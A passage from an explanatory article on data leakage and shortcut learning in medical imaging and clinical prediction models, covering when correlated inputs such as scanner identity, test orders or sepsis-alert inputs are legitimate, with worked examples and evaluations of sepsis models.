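where e₁ is the difference between the actual and predicted ranks for the network under examination, and e₂ is the same difference for the network that predicts the attribute. If the balanced network's ranks suggest that a region should come tenth but the examined network puts it fourth, the difference is −6, which means the region is unexpectedly important. A high partial correlation means that the regions with unexpected importance for the disease are also unexpectedly important for predicting the attribute.

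With the skewed training data, the partial correlation was 0.76 to 0.92 for chest X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans of patients with and without Alzheimer's disease. For the chest X-rays, it fell towards zero as the researchers added training images that broke the link between sex and diagnosis. OSCAR can therefore register a strong shortcut that the researchers planted, but a correlation between maps can't prove that a network used the attribute.

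OSCAR also requires images aligned with one another, a record of the attribute and enough data to train a balanced network. Achara and colleagues tested it only on sex and gender, so its performance on scanners is unknown. In *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024) instead identify the network layers where a shortcut first appears.

### Reporting checklists

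Two checklists cover what researchers should report about models like these. CLAIM, which is for AI in medical imaging, includes where the data came from, how the researchers processed them, and whether the training and test sets share images, patients or institutions. TRIPOD+AI, which is for clinical prediction models more generally, includes the sources and dates of the data, the definition of the outcome, and any differences between the development and evaluation data.

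Answers to these questions would help a reader suspect a leak, but they don't test whether the dataset's files predict the label. Vangala and colleagues want both checklists to include a header-only probe, which they say takes minutes and needs no specialised hardware. Toufah and colleagues similarly recommend reporting probe scores in every paper that uses public mammograms to train a model.

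## When a predictive correlation is legitimate

Tests like these can show that a cancer model relies on the scanner, but they can't show that this is wrong, since the scanner does predict cancer at hospital A. Whether relying on the scanner is acceptable depends on the model's intended use.

### Legitimate for a stated task

Later writers usually start from *Leakage in data mining* (2012), by Kaufman, Stitelman and two of the 2008 competition's winners, Rosset and Perlich. The paper defines leakage as the introduction of information about the label that "should not be legitimately available", and makes legitimacy depend on an explicitly stated goal. An input is legitimate if the people who will use the model can observe it for the purpose of making that prediction. For example, a biopsy result is a legitimate input to a model that predicts how long a cancer patient will live, but not to one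 that helps decide who needs a biopsy.

For predictions about the future, Kaufman and colleagues add what they call the no-time-machine requirement, which is that the model may use only what was known before the outcome. Rosset and colleagues had described the same idea in 2009. If a model makes its prediction at time t and the outcome becomes known at t + Δt, every input in the training data must have the value it had at time t, unaffected by later updates. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), a paper about predicting students' results, puts the rule in a form that amounts to

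inputs at time t = φ(records dated t or earlier)

where φ is any fixed calculation. The order of the steps matters, because the developer has to discard the later records before calculating anything. Suppose a hospital's database stores each patient's total number of scans. A developer who carefully selects records from before each diagnosis, but takes this total as an input, has let in the follow-up scans that patients had because of the diagnosis.

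The rule is hard to follow when people keep updating the database. Rosset and colleagues added the text of companies' websites to their inputs to help predict which companies would buy certain IBM products, but they could get only the current version of each site. Companies that had already bought Websphere, one of the products, often mentioned it there, so the word seemed to predict a purchase that had probably come first. The team removed the obvious words by hand and admitted that subtler leaks might remain. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025) reports a similar problem in models of student dropout, whose performance was implausibly perfect until the researchers removed two administrative variables that dated from after the outcome.

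Kaufman and colleagues propose keeping learning separate from prediction. Whoever collects the data tags each value with the information needed to judge whether it is legitimate, usually a time. The developer then builds the training inputs only from values that would be legitimate for the case in question, and keeps the evaluation cases out of the learning stage.

This check would have caught the hospital name in Google's exercise, but not the scanner. Staff have to choose a scanner before they can scan a patient, so the scanner would pass even if hospital A put an accurate time stamp on every field in its records.

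The requirement also needs some interpretation in cancer detection. A patient with lung cancer already has it when she is scanned, and only the diagnosis comes later. "Before the outcome" therefore has to mean before anyone knows whether she has cancer. It then matters how much somebody already knew when the value was created.

### Effects of the disease and effects of the diagnosis

Rosset and colleagues argue that whether the patient numbers in the 2008 competition count as leakage depends on why the patients were in different groups. If a patient was in her group because she had cancer, which they think was probably the case, using her number would break the rule against using information from the future. But if the groups came from, for example, regions with different cancer rates, a model that serves all of those regions may use the information. Even then, they would prefer a more direct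 measure of whatever causes the difference, since a range of patient numbers is an awkward way to define a population.

The second half of this argument is convincing, but the first half can't be right as it stands, because it would also rule out a tumour's shadow. A "predictive" value becomes a problem when it results from someone having diagnosed the disease. If the organisers searched old records for confirmed cancers to enlarge the dataset, as their explanation suggests, those patients were in their group because of the diagnosis. By contrast, a woman whose doctor felt a lump and sent her to a specialist centre is there because of the disease, which nobody has confirmed yet.

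Some predictors are obvious consequences of a diagnosis. *Controlling Leaks*, an article on statistics.com, describes a prostate-cancer model in which a field recording prostate surgery was an extremely effective predictor. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, cite a study that predicted hypertension using, among other inputs, whether the patient took drugs for it. They object that a new patient would not be taking the drugs yet, and that if she were, the prediction would be trivial. The second objection is about usefulness rather than timing, and it depends on the task. The drugs would be a good clue for someone searching a hospital's records for patients whose hypertension nobody had entered in the right field.

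Missing information can also leak the label. In the pneumonia competition that Rosset's team won in 2008, the organisers deleted the pneumonia codes from patients' records and left everything else. If pneumonia was the only condition in a record, the deletion left no conditions listed, and every such record in the test set was a positive case. Rosset and colleagues estimate that the leak alone gave an AUC of 0.84. The winning entry scored 0.88 and the runner-up 0.83. An automatic method for building features also reached 0.88 without any information about the deleted codes, so an entrant could easily have exploited the leak without knowing.

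A legitimate input does not have to be a cause of the disease. Rosset and colleagues say that causal associations are guaranteed to be legitimate, and that others can be too if they are "legitimately useful for prediction". That condition is circular. The guarantee is also too broad if it covers effects as well as causes, because prostate surgery would then be a legitimate input for predicting prostate cancer. But they are right that non-causal associations can be acceptable. A patient's postcode does not cause cancer, but it may correlate with how much people there smoke or what they breathe at work.

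Perlich applied this to the 2008 images in her interview with Data Skeptic. She said that how people want to use a model determines whether the location it has picked up corrupts it. If the model will only ever run at the sites that supplied the data, perhaps the developer should have given it the location explicitly.

### A score that does not support the claim

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 20 papers from 17 fields that reported errors affecting 329 machine-learning studies, and sorted the leaks into types. Two types are relevant to the scanner. The model may use features that are not legitimate, or the test set may not match the claim researchers make from the score. Another type, poor separation of training and test data, is not hospital A's problem.

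They do not divide illegitimate features into types, because judging a feature takes knowledge of the field. Instead they ask researchers to argue that every feature is legitimate, though one argument may cover a whole set. This works for a table of patient records but is too weak for images, because a developer could justify "the pixels of the scan" in one sentence, which would cover the grain the scanner adds as well as the tumour.

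These types of errors can overturn a result. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 studies that predicted civil wars. In four of them, complex models appeared to beat logistic regression, a much older method, but all four studies had leaks. One used proxies for civil war as inputs. After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the studies, and in the fourth their advantage in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

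Whether a test set matches the distribution of interest depends on what the researchers claim. Kapoor and Narayanan cite Zech and colleagues' pneumonia models as an example of a mismatch, because data from one hospital can't support a claim about pneumonia detection in general. They treat a result's failure to hold in a similar but distinct population as a separate limitation. Hospital A's internal AUC of 0.94 is good evidence that the model ranks hospital A's patients well under the present routing, but poor evidence that it detects lung cancer in CT scans.

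Under Huyen's definition, the same model seemed to have leakage if hospital B bought it but not if hospital A kept it. This is no longer puzzling if leakage is a mismatch between the data and the intended claim, because changing the claim can create a mismatch.

Kapoor and Narayanan also think leakage matters differently in science and in engineering. An engineer often needs only a rough idea of performance and can try the model on a small scale before relying on it. A scientist offers the score itself as evidence, so small errors in it matter more. By this reasoning, hospital A could tolerate the shortcut in a tool for its own patients more easily than a researcher could in a paper. That seems right about evidence, but it leaves out the direct risk that a tool, unlike a paper, can pose to patients.

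#### Inferring one biomarker from another

A score can fail to support a claim even when the data contain no information about the scanner or hospital. Dawood, Branson and colleagues studied models that predict biomarkers from images of tumour tissue in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (*Nature Biomedical Engineering*, 2026). These biomarkers are molecular features of the tumour, such as mutations, that help doctors choose a treatment. Laboratories normally measure them directly, but a model that could predict them from an ordinary slide would be quicker and cheaper.

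The University of Warwick's press release *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* describes the study, which used samples from more than 8,000 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. The researchers found that biomarkers often occur together, so a model can predict one by recognising another. For example, mutations in the BRAF gene often accompany microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA. When the researchers tested models within a single subgroup, such as only the tumours with MSI, accuracy fell substantially.

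A hypothetical example shows how much a correlated biomarker could contribute to a model's AUC. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tumours have a BRAF mutation, and MSI is present in 60 of those 100 and in 90 of the other 900. A model that detects MSI perfectly but has no other information about BRAF would predict BRAF mutations with an AUC of 0.75. Among the 150 tumours with MSI, its AUC would be 0.50, no better than chance. A doctor may need the BRAF result for exactly these tumours, because a BRAF mutation in a colorectal tumour with MSI makes an inherited cause less likely.

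MSI is part of the tumour's biology, not a collection artefact. It is available when the model makes its prediction, it doesn't result from a diagnosis, and its link with BRAF would probably hold at other hospitals too. The claim is still wrong, because the developer is presenting an MSI detector as a BRAF detector.

The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions* describes the study's ideal model as one that predicts a biomarker only from that biomarker's own effects on the tissue. Some users don't need a model that meets this standard. A laboratory deciding which tumours to test first can use a probability of BRAF mutation inferred from MSI, as long as the two occur together as often in its own patients as in the training data. The University of Warwick release says such models may be useful for triage and research but should not be treated as replacements for molecular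 tests.

The researchers also compared the models with tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cells look, which is usually already available for a patient who has had a biopsy. For certain tasks, the models scored just over 80%, while grade alone scored about 75%. The difference of about five points is a better measure of what the models contribute than the 80% score. The similar scores do not show that the models used grade, since two predictors can reach similar scores in different ways.

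The journal's reviewers were divided, according to Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*. One called the paper excellent and said it should be required reading in the field once some issues were fixed. Another thought that differences between the patient groups could explain some of the results, and asked whether each subgroup had enough training samples for the task. A third asked whether the researchers' choice of models was at fault, and why anyone would accept a prediction that is 90% accurate when a direct test is available. In reply, the researchers pointed to results with foundation models and wrote that these methods can't replace molecular testing on their own. The foundation-model results partly answer the question about the choice of models. The concern about sample numbers is harder to dismiss, because performance can drop within a small group for several reasons.

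### Using whatever predicts, or only what survives a change

These disputes reflect two views about which correlations a model may use. On the predictive view, it may use any that are available in time and lead to better decisions, whatever the reason they work. On the causal view, it should use only those that still hold when the environment changes, such as after a move to another hospital or a new booking policy.

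People who hold the causal view often draw diagrams in which an arrow means that one thing affects another. At hospital A, two paths lead from the disease to the image:

cancer → shadow → image

cancer → symptoms → doctor's suspicion → choice of scanner → image

The scanner and the shadow both carry real information about cancer. But suspicion of cancer affects the choice of scanner because of a policy at hospital A, which hospital B doesn't have. The link between cancer and the shadow depends mainly on the human body.

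Castro, Walker and Glocker's *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2020) recommends drawing the causal diagram before training a model. It also notes that diagnosis usually runs against the arrows, from an image back to the disease that caused it, so a causal approach can't limit a model to using only causes. In their work on health-care models, Subbaswamy and Saria consider which arrows could change between sites and look for predictors that don't depend on those arrows.

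In a 2021 paper on counterfactual invariance, Veitch and colleagues set the goal that a model's prediction for a patient should stay the same if she had gone to the other scanner and nothing else about her were different. In a diagram like hospital A's, this implies that the model's scores should have the same distribution on both scanners among patients with cancer, and likewise among patients without cancer, which a developer can check from observed data. A model that uses only the shadow passes this check, because the shadow appears in 60% of cancer patients on either machine, but a model that also uses the scanner fails. The check is less reliable with real patients, because doctors may send those with larger tumours to the better machine, and then even a model that used only anatomy would fail.

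Suppose now that each hospital follows up everyone whose estimated chance of cancer is above 10%.

| Patients flagged, with cancer / without | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Model using shadow and scanner | 90 / 90 | 18 / 162 |
| Model using shadow only | 60 / 135 | 60 / 135 |

At hospital A, a model that uses scanner identity finds 30 more cancers and raises 45 fewer false alarms than one that doesn't. At hospital B, the same model misses 82 of the 100 patients with cancer.

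A defender of the predictive view can reply that hospital A differs from hospital B, and that its patients should not get a worse model because of a change that may never come. No relation is completely safe. The shadow was harder to see on hospital D's older machines, and cancer rates vary from place to place, yet no sensible doctor ignores either. If the routing changes, the hospital can retrain the model or use a method that adapts it to the new conditions.

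However, the hospital may not find out in time. Suppose the advanced scanner breaks down and everyone goes to the standard one. The scans look technically normal and the software raises no error, but the model's highest estimate for any patient is now 4.7%, so it flags nobody and misses all 100 cancers. Confirming those cancers could take months. If the hospital instead bought enough advanced scanners for everyone, the lowest estimate would be 32% and the model would flag all 1,000 patients, which the staff would at least notice. Introducing the model may also change the routing unintentionally, because doctors who trust it may take less care over which scanner to book.

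The predictive view has a problem even if nothing changes. The 180 patients whom the model flags at hospital A are exactly those who went to the advanced scanner, so the hospital could have printed the same list from its booking system. No doctor had suspected the ten cancers among patients on the standard scanner. The model flags none of these ten patients, while the model with the much lower AUC flags six, along with about 122 healthy patients. Including the scanner therefore greatly improves the AUC but not the decisions, at least if the people using the model are the doctors who booked the scans. This is a reason to leave the scanner out even by the predictive view's own standard.

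### Six questions about a suspicious input

These arguments lead to a list of questions for a developer who has found a suspicious correlation. No source gives the whole list, so the selection and order are a synthesis. Questions about facts come first because an unfavourable answer to one can settle the matter without a debate about uses and harms.

1. Is the value known at prediction time? This is the no-time-machine requirement of Kaufman and colleagues.
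2. Did the outcome or its diagnosis produce the value? Rosset and colleagues ask whether having cancer determined a patient's group. The distinction between effects of the disease and effects of the diagnosis is a synthesis.
3. Will the relation hold where people use the model, and for as long as they use it? This comes from the causal view.
4. Does the value add to what the user already knows? This is a synthesis, based on Kapoor and Narayanan's remark about hypertension drugs and Dawood and colleagues' comparison with tumour grade.
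5. Does the score still support the claim that people make for the model? Kapoor and Narayanan ask this about test sets, and the biomarker study shows why it matters for features too.
6. Whom does a failure harm? This is a synthesis.

The table applies them to four inputs, the last of which is the patient's region. Suppose a model serves two regions with equal numbers of patients, and 15% of patients in the first region and 5% in the second have cancer. A patient with a shadow then has a 41% chance of cancer in the first region and a 17% chance in the second.

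| | Routed scanner | Missing hospital name | 2008 patient number | Regional prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known in time? | Yes | Not for most new patients | New patients would have no comparable number | Yes |
| Produced by outcome or diagnosis? | By suspicion, before diagnosis | Often by suspicion or diagnosis | Apparently by diagnosis | Mostly not |
| Will the relation hold? | At hospital A, until routing changes | Not for patients without a hospital | Only in data compiled the same way | Probably for years |
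| Adds to what the user knows? | Not for the doctor who booked it | Nothing when blank | Nothing about the patient herself | Somewhat |
| Score supports the claim? | Only for hospital A's own patients | No | Only within the competition | For a patient's risk, not for reading scans |
| Whom does a failure harm? | Patients with unsuspected cancer | Patients not yet assigned | Patients wrongly cleared | Patients with cancer in the low-rate region |
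| Verdict | Remove from a scan reader | Remove | Remove | Keep, and state openly |

The hospital name fails the first question, so the others hardly matter. A real hospital does give each patient a number before her scan, but a new patient would not belong to any of the competition's groups.

Regional prevalence does best, but ranking patients by region alone would give an AUC of 0.64 on the combined data. The developer should therefore report the AUC within each region, as with Zech and colleagues' pooled hospitals. The developer should also find out why the rates differ. If one region has more specialists looking for cancer, its higher rate comes partly from more diagnosis, and using that rate would give lower scores to patients who already have less access to care.

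The scanner passes the timing question, and it also passes the second question if doctors chose it before they had a diagnosis. But patients often have more scans after a biopsy has confirmed cancer, to see how far it has spread, and the hospital may well use its best machine for those. Suppose 40 of the 90 cancer patients on hospital A's advanced scanner were having these follow-up scans. Their diagnosis determined which scanner they got, so the developer should remove them. That leaves 50 of 60 cancer patients on the advanced machine, or 83%, compared with 10% of patients without cancer. The likelihood ratio falls only from 9 to 8.3. Nearly all of the shortcut remains, so the decision depends on the later questions.

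The answers to these questions depend on how the model will be used. For a product that other hospitals will buy to find tumours in scans, relying on scanner identity fails on stability, on the information it adds and on the claim made for the product. A radiologist at hospital A who reads the scan without knowing why the patient came might learn something from the scanner's identity, but the model would be presenting a colleague's suspicion to her as an independent finding. Anyone who then combined the model's output with that suspicion would count the suspicion twice.

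Using scanner identity as an input is easiest to justify when the model only decides the order in which hospital A's radiologists read their scans. It helps put the likelier cancers first, and a patient placed wrongly still gets a full reading, only later. Even then, Rosset and colleagues' preference for a more direct measure applies. The doctor's stated reason for ordering the scan carries most of the same information and would still be available if the hospital replaced its machines.

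## Inputs that record what clinicians already suspected

Diagnosis codes are easy to reject as inputs to a model that predicts events during a hospital stay. As *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* points out, staff finalise them only after the patient has gone home, so they reflect what happened during the stay. A doctor's choice of scanner, the tests she orders and the drugs she starts are harder to judge. These can precede the diagnosis and be available when the model runs, but they predict disease because a trained person examined the patient and acted on what she found. Whether a model should use them depends largely on who will read its output and what that person already knows.

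### Counting one suspicion twice

At hospital A, 10% of patients have cancer, but 50% of those on the advanced scanner do. Suppose a doctor books that scanner because she is worried about a patient, and her worries are right as often as her colleagues'. If she judges her own reliability well, she already puts the chance of cancer at 50% (odds of 1). A model that recognises the scanner and has no other evidence also gives 50%.

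The two estimates agree because both are based on her worry. But she may treat the model's output as a second opinion. She might reason that the model has raised an average patient's chance from 10% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 9, and then apply the same factor to her own estimate.

suspicion counted once: 1/9 × 9 = 1, or 50%

suspicion counted twice: 1/9 × 9 × 9 = 9, or 90%

Doctors who reasoned like this would expect 162 cancers among the 180 patients on the advanced scanner, when there are 90.

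On the standard scanner, the same mistake gives false reassurance. A doctor who sees little cause for concern starts with a 1.2% chance of cancer, or odds of 1/81. If she takes the model's low estimate as new evidence, she divides the odds by 9 again and reaches 0.14%. Doctors would then expect about one cancer among the 820 patients on this scanner, when there are ten. This error is probably more dangerous than a false alarm, which further tests can correct, because nobody may order those tests for a patient who seems safe.

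A model that also uses the anatomy is harder to interpret. If the patient on the advanced scanner has a shadow, the model's estimate is 80%, and its odds are 36 times those of an average patient. The shadow contributes a factor of 4, and the doctor's own suspicion contributes a factor of 9. Her odds already include her suspicion, so she should multiply them only by 4, which gives 80%, but if she multiplies by 36, she reaches 97%. To avoid this error, she would have to know how much each factor contributed, and a neural network doesn't normally output that.

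Knowing which scanner was used is more useful to someone who has not seen the patient. Suppose one radiologist must read all 1,000 scans, and the hospital uses a model only to order them. In a random order, the average patient with cancer comes about 500th. Ordering the scans by the shadow alone moves the average to 298th, and adding the scanner moves it to 104th. Adding the scanner also moves the ten patients whose cancers no doctor suspected back from 298th to 408th on average, which is still earlier than in a random order.

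Some risk of double counting remains, because the radiologist's report goes back to the doctor who booked the scan. If a scan's place at the top of the queue makes the radiologist more likely to call a faint mark suspicious, the report will seem to confirm the doctor's worry when it is partly a result of that worry.

Even the booking doctor could learn from the 50% if she used it to check her estimate rather than as additional evidence. If she had put the chance at 80%, she should lower it, because the hospital's records show that only half of such suspicions turn out to be right.

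### Test orders and hospital charges

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied how well 272 common laboratory tests predicted three-year survival among 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests (86%), whether the test was ordered was associated with survival, regardless of the result. For 118 of 174 tests (68%), the timing of the order (the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the last test of the same kind) predicted survival more accurately than the result did.

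Doctors often use white blood cell counts to look for infection, but the timing of the test can also indicate how sick a patient is. Agniel and colleagues found that 85.4% of patients with a normal count at 4 am survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. A repeat test within a day is an even worse sign. Of patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test, 78.9% survived, compared with 97.4% of those with a low count after a gap of at least a year.

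The results are still informative. Over all hours, 94.3% of patients with a normal count survived, compared with 86.7% of those with a low count and 87.9% of those with a high one. A single result is also a fairly weak basis for comparison, because doctors read results together with symptoms and other tests. Not every order reflects a doctor's worry, since 22 of the tests were associated with better survival, including tests typical of routine check-ups.

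Cancer patients' records also reflect what clinicians suspected. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* lists tests ordered on clinical suspicion among its sources of bias. The researchers used a model to fill in values for tests that nobody had ordered, but the prediction model still had access to some information about which tests doctors had chosen. Like deleting a scanner's name from the file header, filling in missing values can therefore leave a model with information about how the data were collected.

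Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a model could do with almost nothing except clinicians' actions. They used itemised billing charges from 42.9 million admissions at 973 American hospitals. The charges list the tests, drugs and procedures of a patient's first day but contain no test results, vital signs or doctors' notes. The researchers added demographic details and facts about the admission, such as whether it was an emergency. They compared their models with another group's published models, which used full medical records.

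| Outcome | AUC, charges and admission details | AUC, full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The charge models scored almost as well as the published models with less data. They had data only up to midnight, so a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm supplied half an hour of charges, while the published models had a full 24 hours of records. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with scores like these may be "looking over clinician's shoulders", and that a model meant to guide decisions about individual patients should have to score higher.

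That is a sensible minimum, but, as with tumour grade, similar scores don't show that the full-record models used the same information. The published models also came from two hospitals with different patients, and the charge models' inputs included age, which predicts death whether or not a doctor suspects anything.

One of the paper's examples concerns troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A model may learn that a heart attack is more likely when a doctor has ordered a troponin test, but the doctor has already considered that possibility. The model's prediction can also be out of date. If a test for a dangerous condition comes back normal, the doctor may rule the condition out, but a model that receives the order and not the result will still predict a high risk.

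### Sepsis alerts before and after clinicians act

A model that reads a scan usually makes one prediction, but many hospital alerts update every few minutes while staff are ordering tests and starting treatment. The inputs to these alerts therefore contain more and more of the staff's own conclusions. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that the no-time-machine rule is too simple for clinical models, and recommends considering the cadence, perspective and applicability of predictions. These terms appear to refer to how often a model makes predictions, from whose point of view, and for which patients or decisions.

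Under the framework, label leakage can be appropriate or inappropriate, whereas under Kaufman and colleagues' definition all leakage is illegitimate. The two approaches differ mostly in vocabulary, since in both, whether an input is acceptable depends on how people will use the prediction. At hospital A, the same model with the same inputs serves the radiologist's queue and the booking doctor's decision, but the two uses differ in perspective.

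Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is the best-studied case. The software company Epic supplies a widely used model that scores patients' sepsis risk throughout their stay. The original version used antibiotics as an input, and doctors often start antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues evaluated this version on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They scored the model with three cut-off times. The earliest was when staff first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (which looks for bacteria) or a lactate measurement (a blood test for signs that tissues lack oxygen). In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

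| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, sepsis was about as common among flagged patients as among all patients, so an alert had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and gave staff almost no information about who had sepsis.

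Part of the fall occurs because less information exists early in a stay. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nurses' scores and patient history but no clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51), when they moved the cut-off from the formal criteria to the first order. The AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so perhaps only the difference of 0.06 reflects a reliance on what clinicians had done. This is a rough estimate, because the two models differed in other ways.

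The AUC may have fallen below 0.5 because the researchers represented each stay by its highest score. A patient with sepsis whose scores stopped counting after a few hours had few chances to reach a high one, while a patient without sepsis could have several days of scores. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a related leak in training data. If developers cut off the records of patients with sepsis at its onset but keep the others until discharge, the time since admission helps reveal the label.

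A model's measured performance can depend heavily on how researchers summarise its repeated predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested Epic's updated model on 31,951 stays. Its AUC was 0.86 when they took each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately.

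#### The updated model

Two larger evaluations of the updated model in 2026 found much less dependence on clinicians' orders. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, each of which had tuned the model on its own records. The AUC for predictions made before the onset of sepsis was between 0.82 and 0.92. Counting only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture lowered it to between 0.80 and 0.90. At Michigan, where the original model had performed badly, it fell only from 0.82 to 0.80.

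Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the model on 198,494 visits in the Mass General Brigham system without showing its scores to staff. Under Sepsis-3, the definition Wong and colleagues had used, the AUC was 0.89. It did not fall when they counted only predictions made before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate order.

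Dutta and colleagues nevertheless report no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis. A fall of 0.14 is hard to describe that way, though it may not be due to leakage. Precision, which tends to rise when a disease is more common in the tested group, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same cut-off. This suggests that the group had changed and the remaining patients were sicker and harder to tell apart. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the model's AUC was also 0.75 without any cut-off.

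These results are good evidence that the original model's failure isn't typical of all sepsis alerts. The updated model's predictions may still depend on clinicians' decisions, since Dutta and colleagues list drugs and procedures among its inputs. Its alerts also remained imprecise. At the threshold where the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients at Wong and colleagues' four sites had sepsis.

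#### Suspicion in the label

Clinicians' suspicion affects the label as well as the inputs, so the label favours models that agree with clinicians. Under Sepsis-3 as Wong and colleagues applied it, a patient had a suspected infection only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated therefore counted as not having it, and a model's correct alarm for that patient would have counted as false.

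The recorded time of onset can also make a model look more useful than it is. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time, so a model that predicts sepsis five hours before that time could still be two hours behind them. Clinicians may spot sepsis sooner when reading a short description than they would on a busy ward, so the real gap may be shorter than seven hours.

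A model can score well on patients whom clinicians already suspect without copying the clinicians. *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* reports that a model caught 97.5% of sepsis cases in which staff had begun screening within 30 minutes of triage, and 76% of those in which they had not. Some of the gap could come from inputs that record the staff's concern, but a patient with a high fever and very low blood pressure is also an easy case for both the model and the staff. The 76% is more relevant to whether the model helps, because it represents 1,635 patients for whom screening had not begun, but the model's usefulness also depends on how many false alarms it raised.

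### Uses for a record of suspicion

Agniel and colleagues argue against discarding the traces of clinicians' decisions, because those traces carry information about patients' health that researchers can use if they model the process explicitly. A hospital manager deciding how many intensive-care beds to staff tomorrow needs only a summary of what hundreds of clinicians already believe, and their orders provide one. A model can help her without discovering anything the doctors have missed. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest using such models for this kind of planning and for estimates about whole groups of patients.

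They also suggest comparing a model based on clinicians' actions with one based on direct evidence such as an image. If the first predicts a low risk and the second a high one, either the clinician has missed something or the image model is wrong, and both possibilities are worth checking.

At hospital A, this comparison would pick out the roughly 128 patients who have a shadow but went to the standard scanner, including six of the ten whose cancers no doctor suspected. A model that combines the shadow with the scanner gives each of these patients a 4.7% probability of cancer. That is the better estimate at hospital A, but it conceals the disagreement between the shadow and the doctor's choice of scanner. A hospital that wants to catch its doctors' oversights should therefore keep the evidence from the image separate from the evidence from the scanner choice.

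The main objection to using doctors' suspicion as an input is that the model then helps least with the cases doctors are worst at recognizing. If doctors are slow to suspect lung cancer in non-smokers, they will send fewer of them to the advanced scanner. A model that treats use of that scanner as a sign of cancer will then also underestimate the risk in non-smokers who have the disease. This matters more for deciding which patients need a biopsy than for staffing a ward.

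### When staff act on the score

Once a hospital uses a model, its staff may order tests and book scanners partly because of the model's scores. The inputs then partly reflect those scores, whereas in the training data they recorded only what clinicians independently suspected.

Suppose hospital A adopts a rule that staff must repeat a standard scan on the advanced machine whenever the model's estimate is above 4%. The rule applies to the 128 patients with a shadow on the standard scanner, whose estimate is 4.7%. If the repeat scan shows the same shadow and nothing new, the model's estimate rises to 80%, because patients in the training data were scanned on the advanced machine when a doctor was worried. Here the model's own estimate triggered the repeat scan, not a doctor's worry, so the true chance of cancer is still 4.7%.

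The rule also changes the correlation between scanner and cancer. If we count each patient under the last machine used, the advanced scanner now has 96 patients with cancer and about 212 without, and its likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 4. A model retrained on these records would learn the new ratio, which would change again if staff responded differently to the retrained model.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe how a doctor who sees an unexpectedly high predicted risk may depart from her usual practice and order extra tests to find out why. Her orders then differ from those in the training data, and the model's inputs reflect behaviour that its own prediction caused.

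Clinicians can also change the labels by acting on the scores. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have affected when and how often clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, which could have inflated the model's measured accuracy. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so an alert that prompts them could make the patient more likely to meet it. An alert could also lower measured accuracy if it leads to early treatment that prevents organ damage, because the patient may then never meet the definition and the useful alert would count as a false alarm.

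Wong and colleagues suggest that the effect was small because sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the updated model was introduced, and because all four health systems already used alerts from the original version, so the workflow barely changed. The stable rates are only partial evidence, since alerts could change which patients receive a diagnosis without changing how many do. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.89 in a test where staff saw no scores, which is within the range of 0.82 to 0.92 that Wong and colleagues found in live use. This also suggests a small effect, though the hospitals were different.

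A silent test of this kind avoids feedback, but it can't show how the model will perform once staff respond to it. Wong and colleagues could not run both versions silently because the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. A hospital in that position can at least record whether each order came before or after staff saw a score, so developers can separate the clinicians' own suspicions from those the model prompted.

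## Removing the shortcut and what removal costs

Suppose hospital A decides that its cancer model should not use information about the scanner. If the developer removes that information completely and leaves the shadow untouched, the AUC falls from 0.94 to 0.73 at hospital A and rises from 0.66 to 0.73 at hospital B. A team that picks models by their internal score at hospital A will therefore keep picking the one with the shortcut. The balanced test set is a better guide because removing the scanner information raises the AUC on that set from 0.68 to 0.73.

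### Collecting different data

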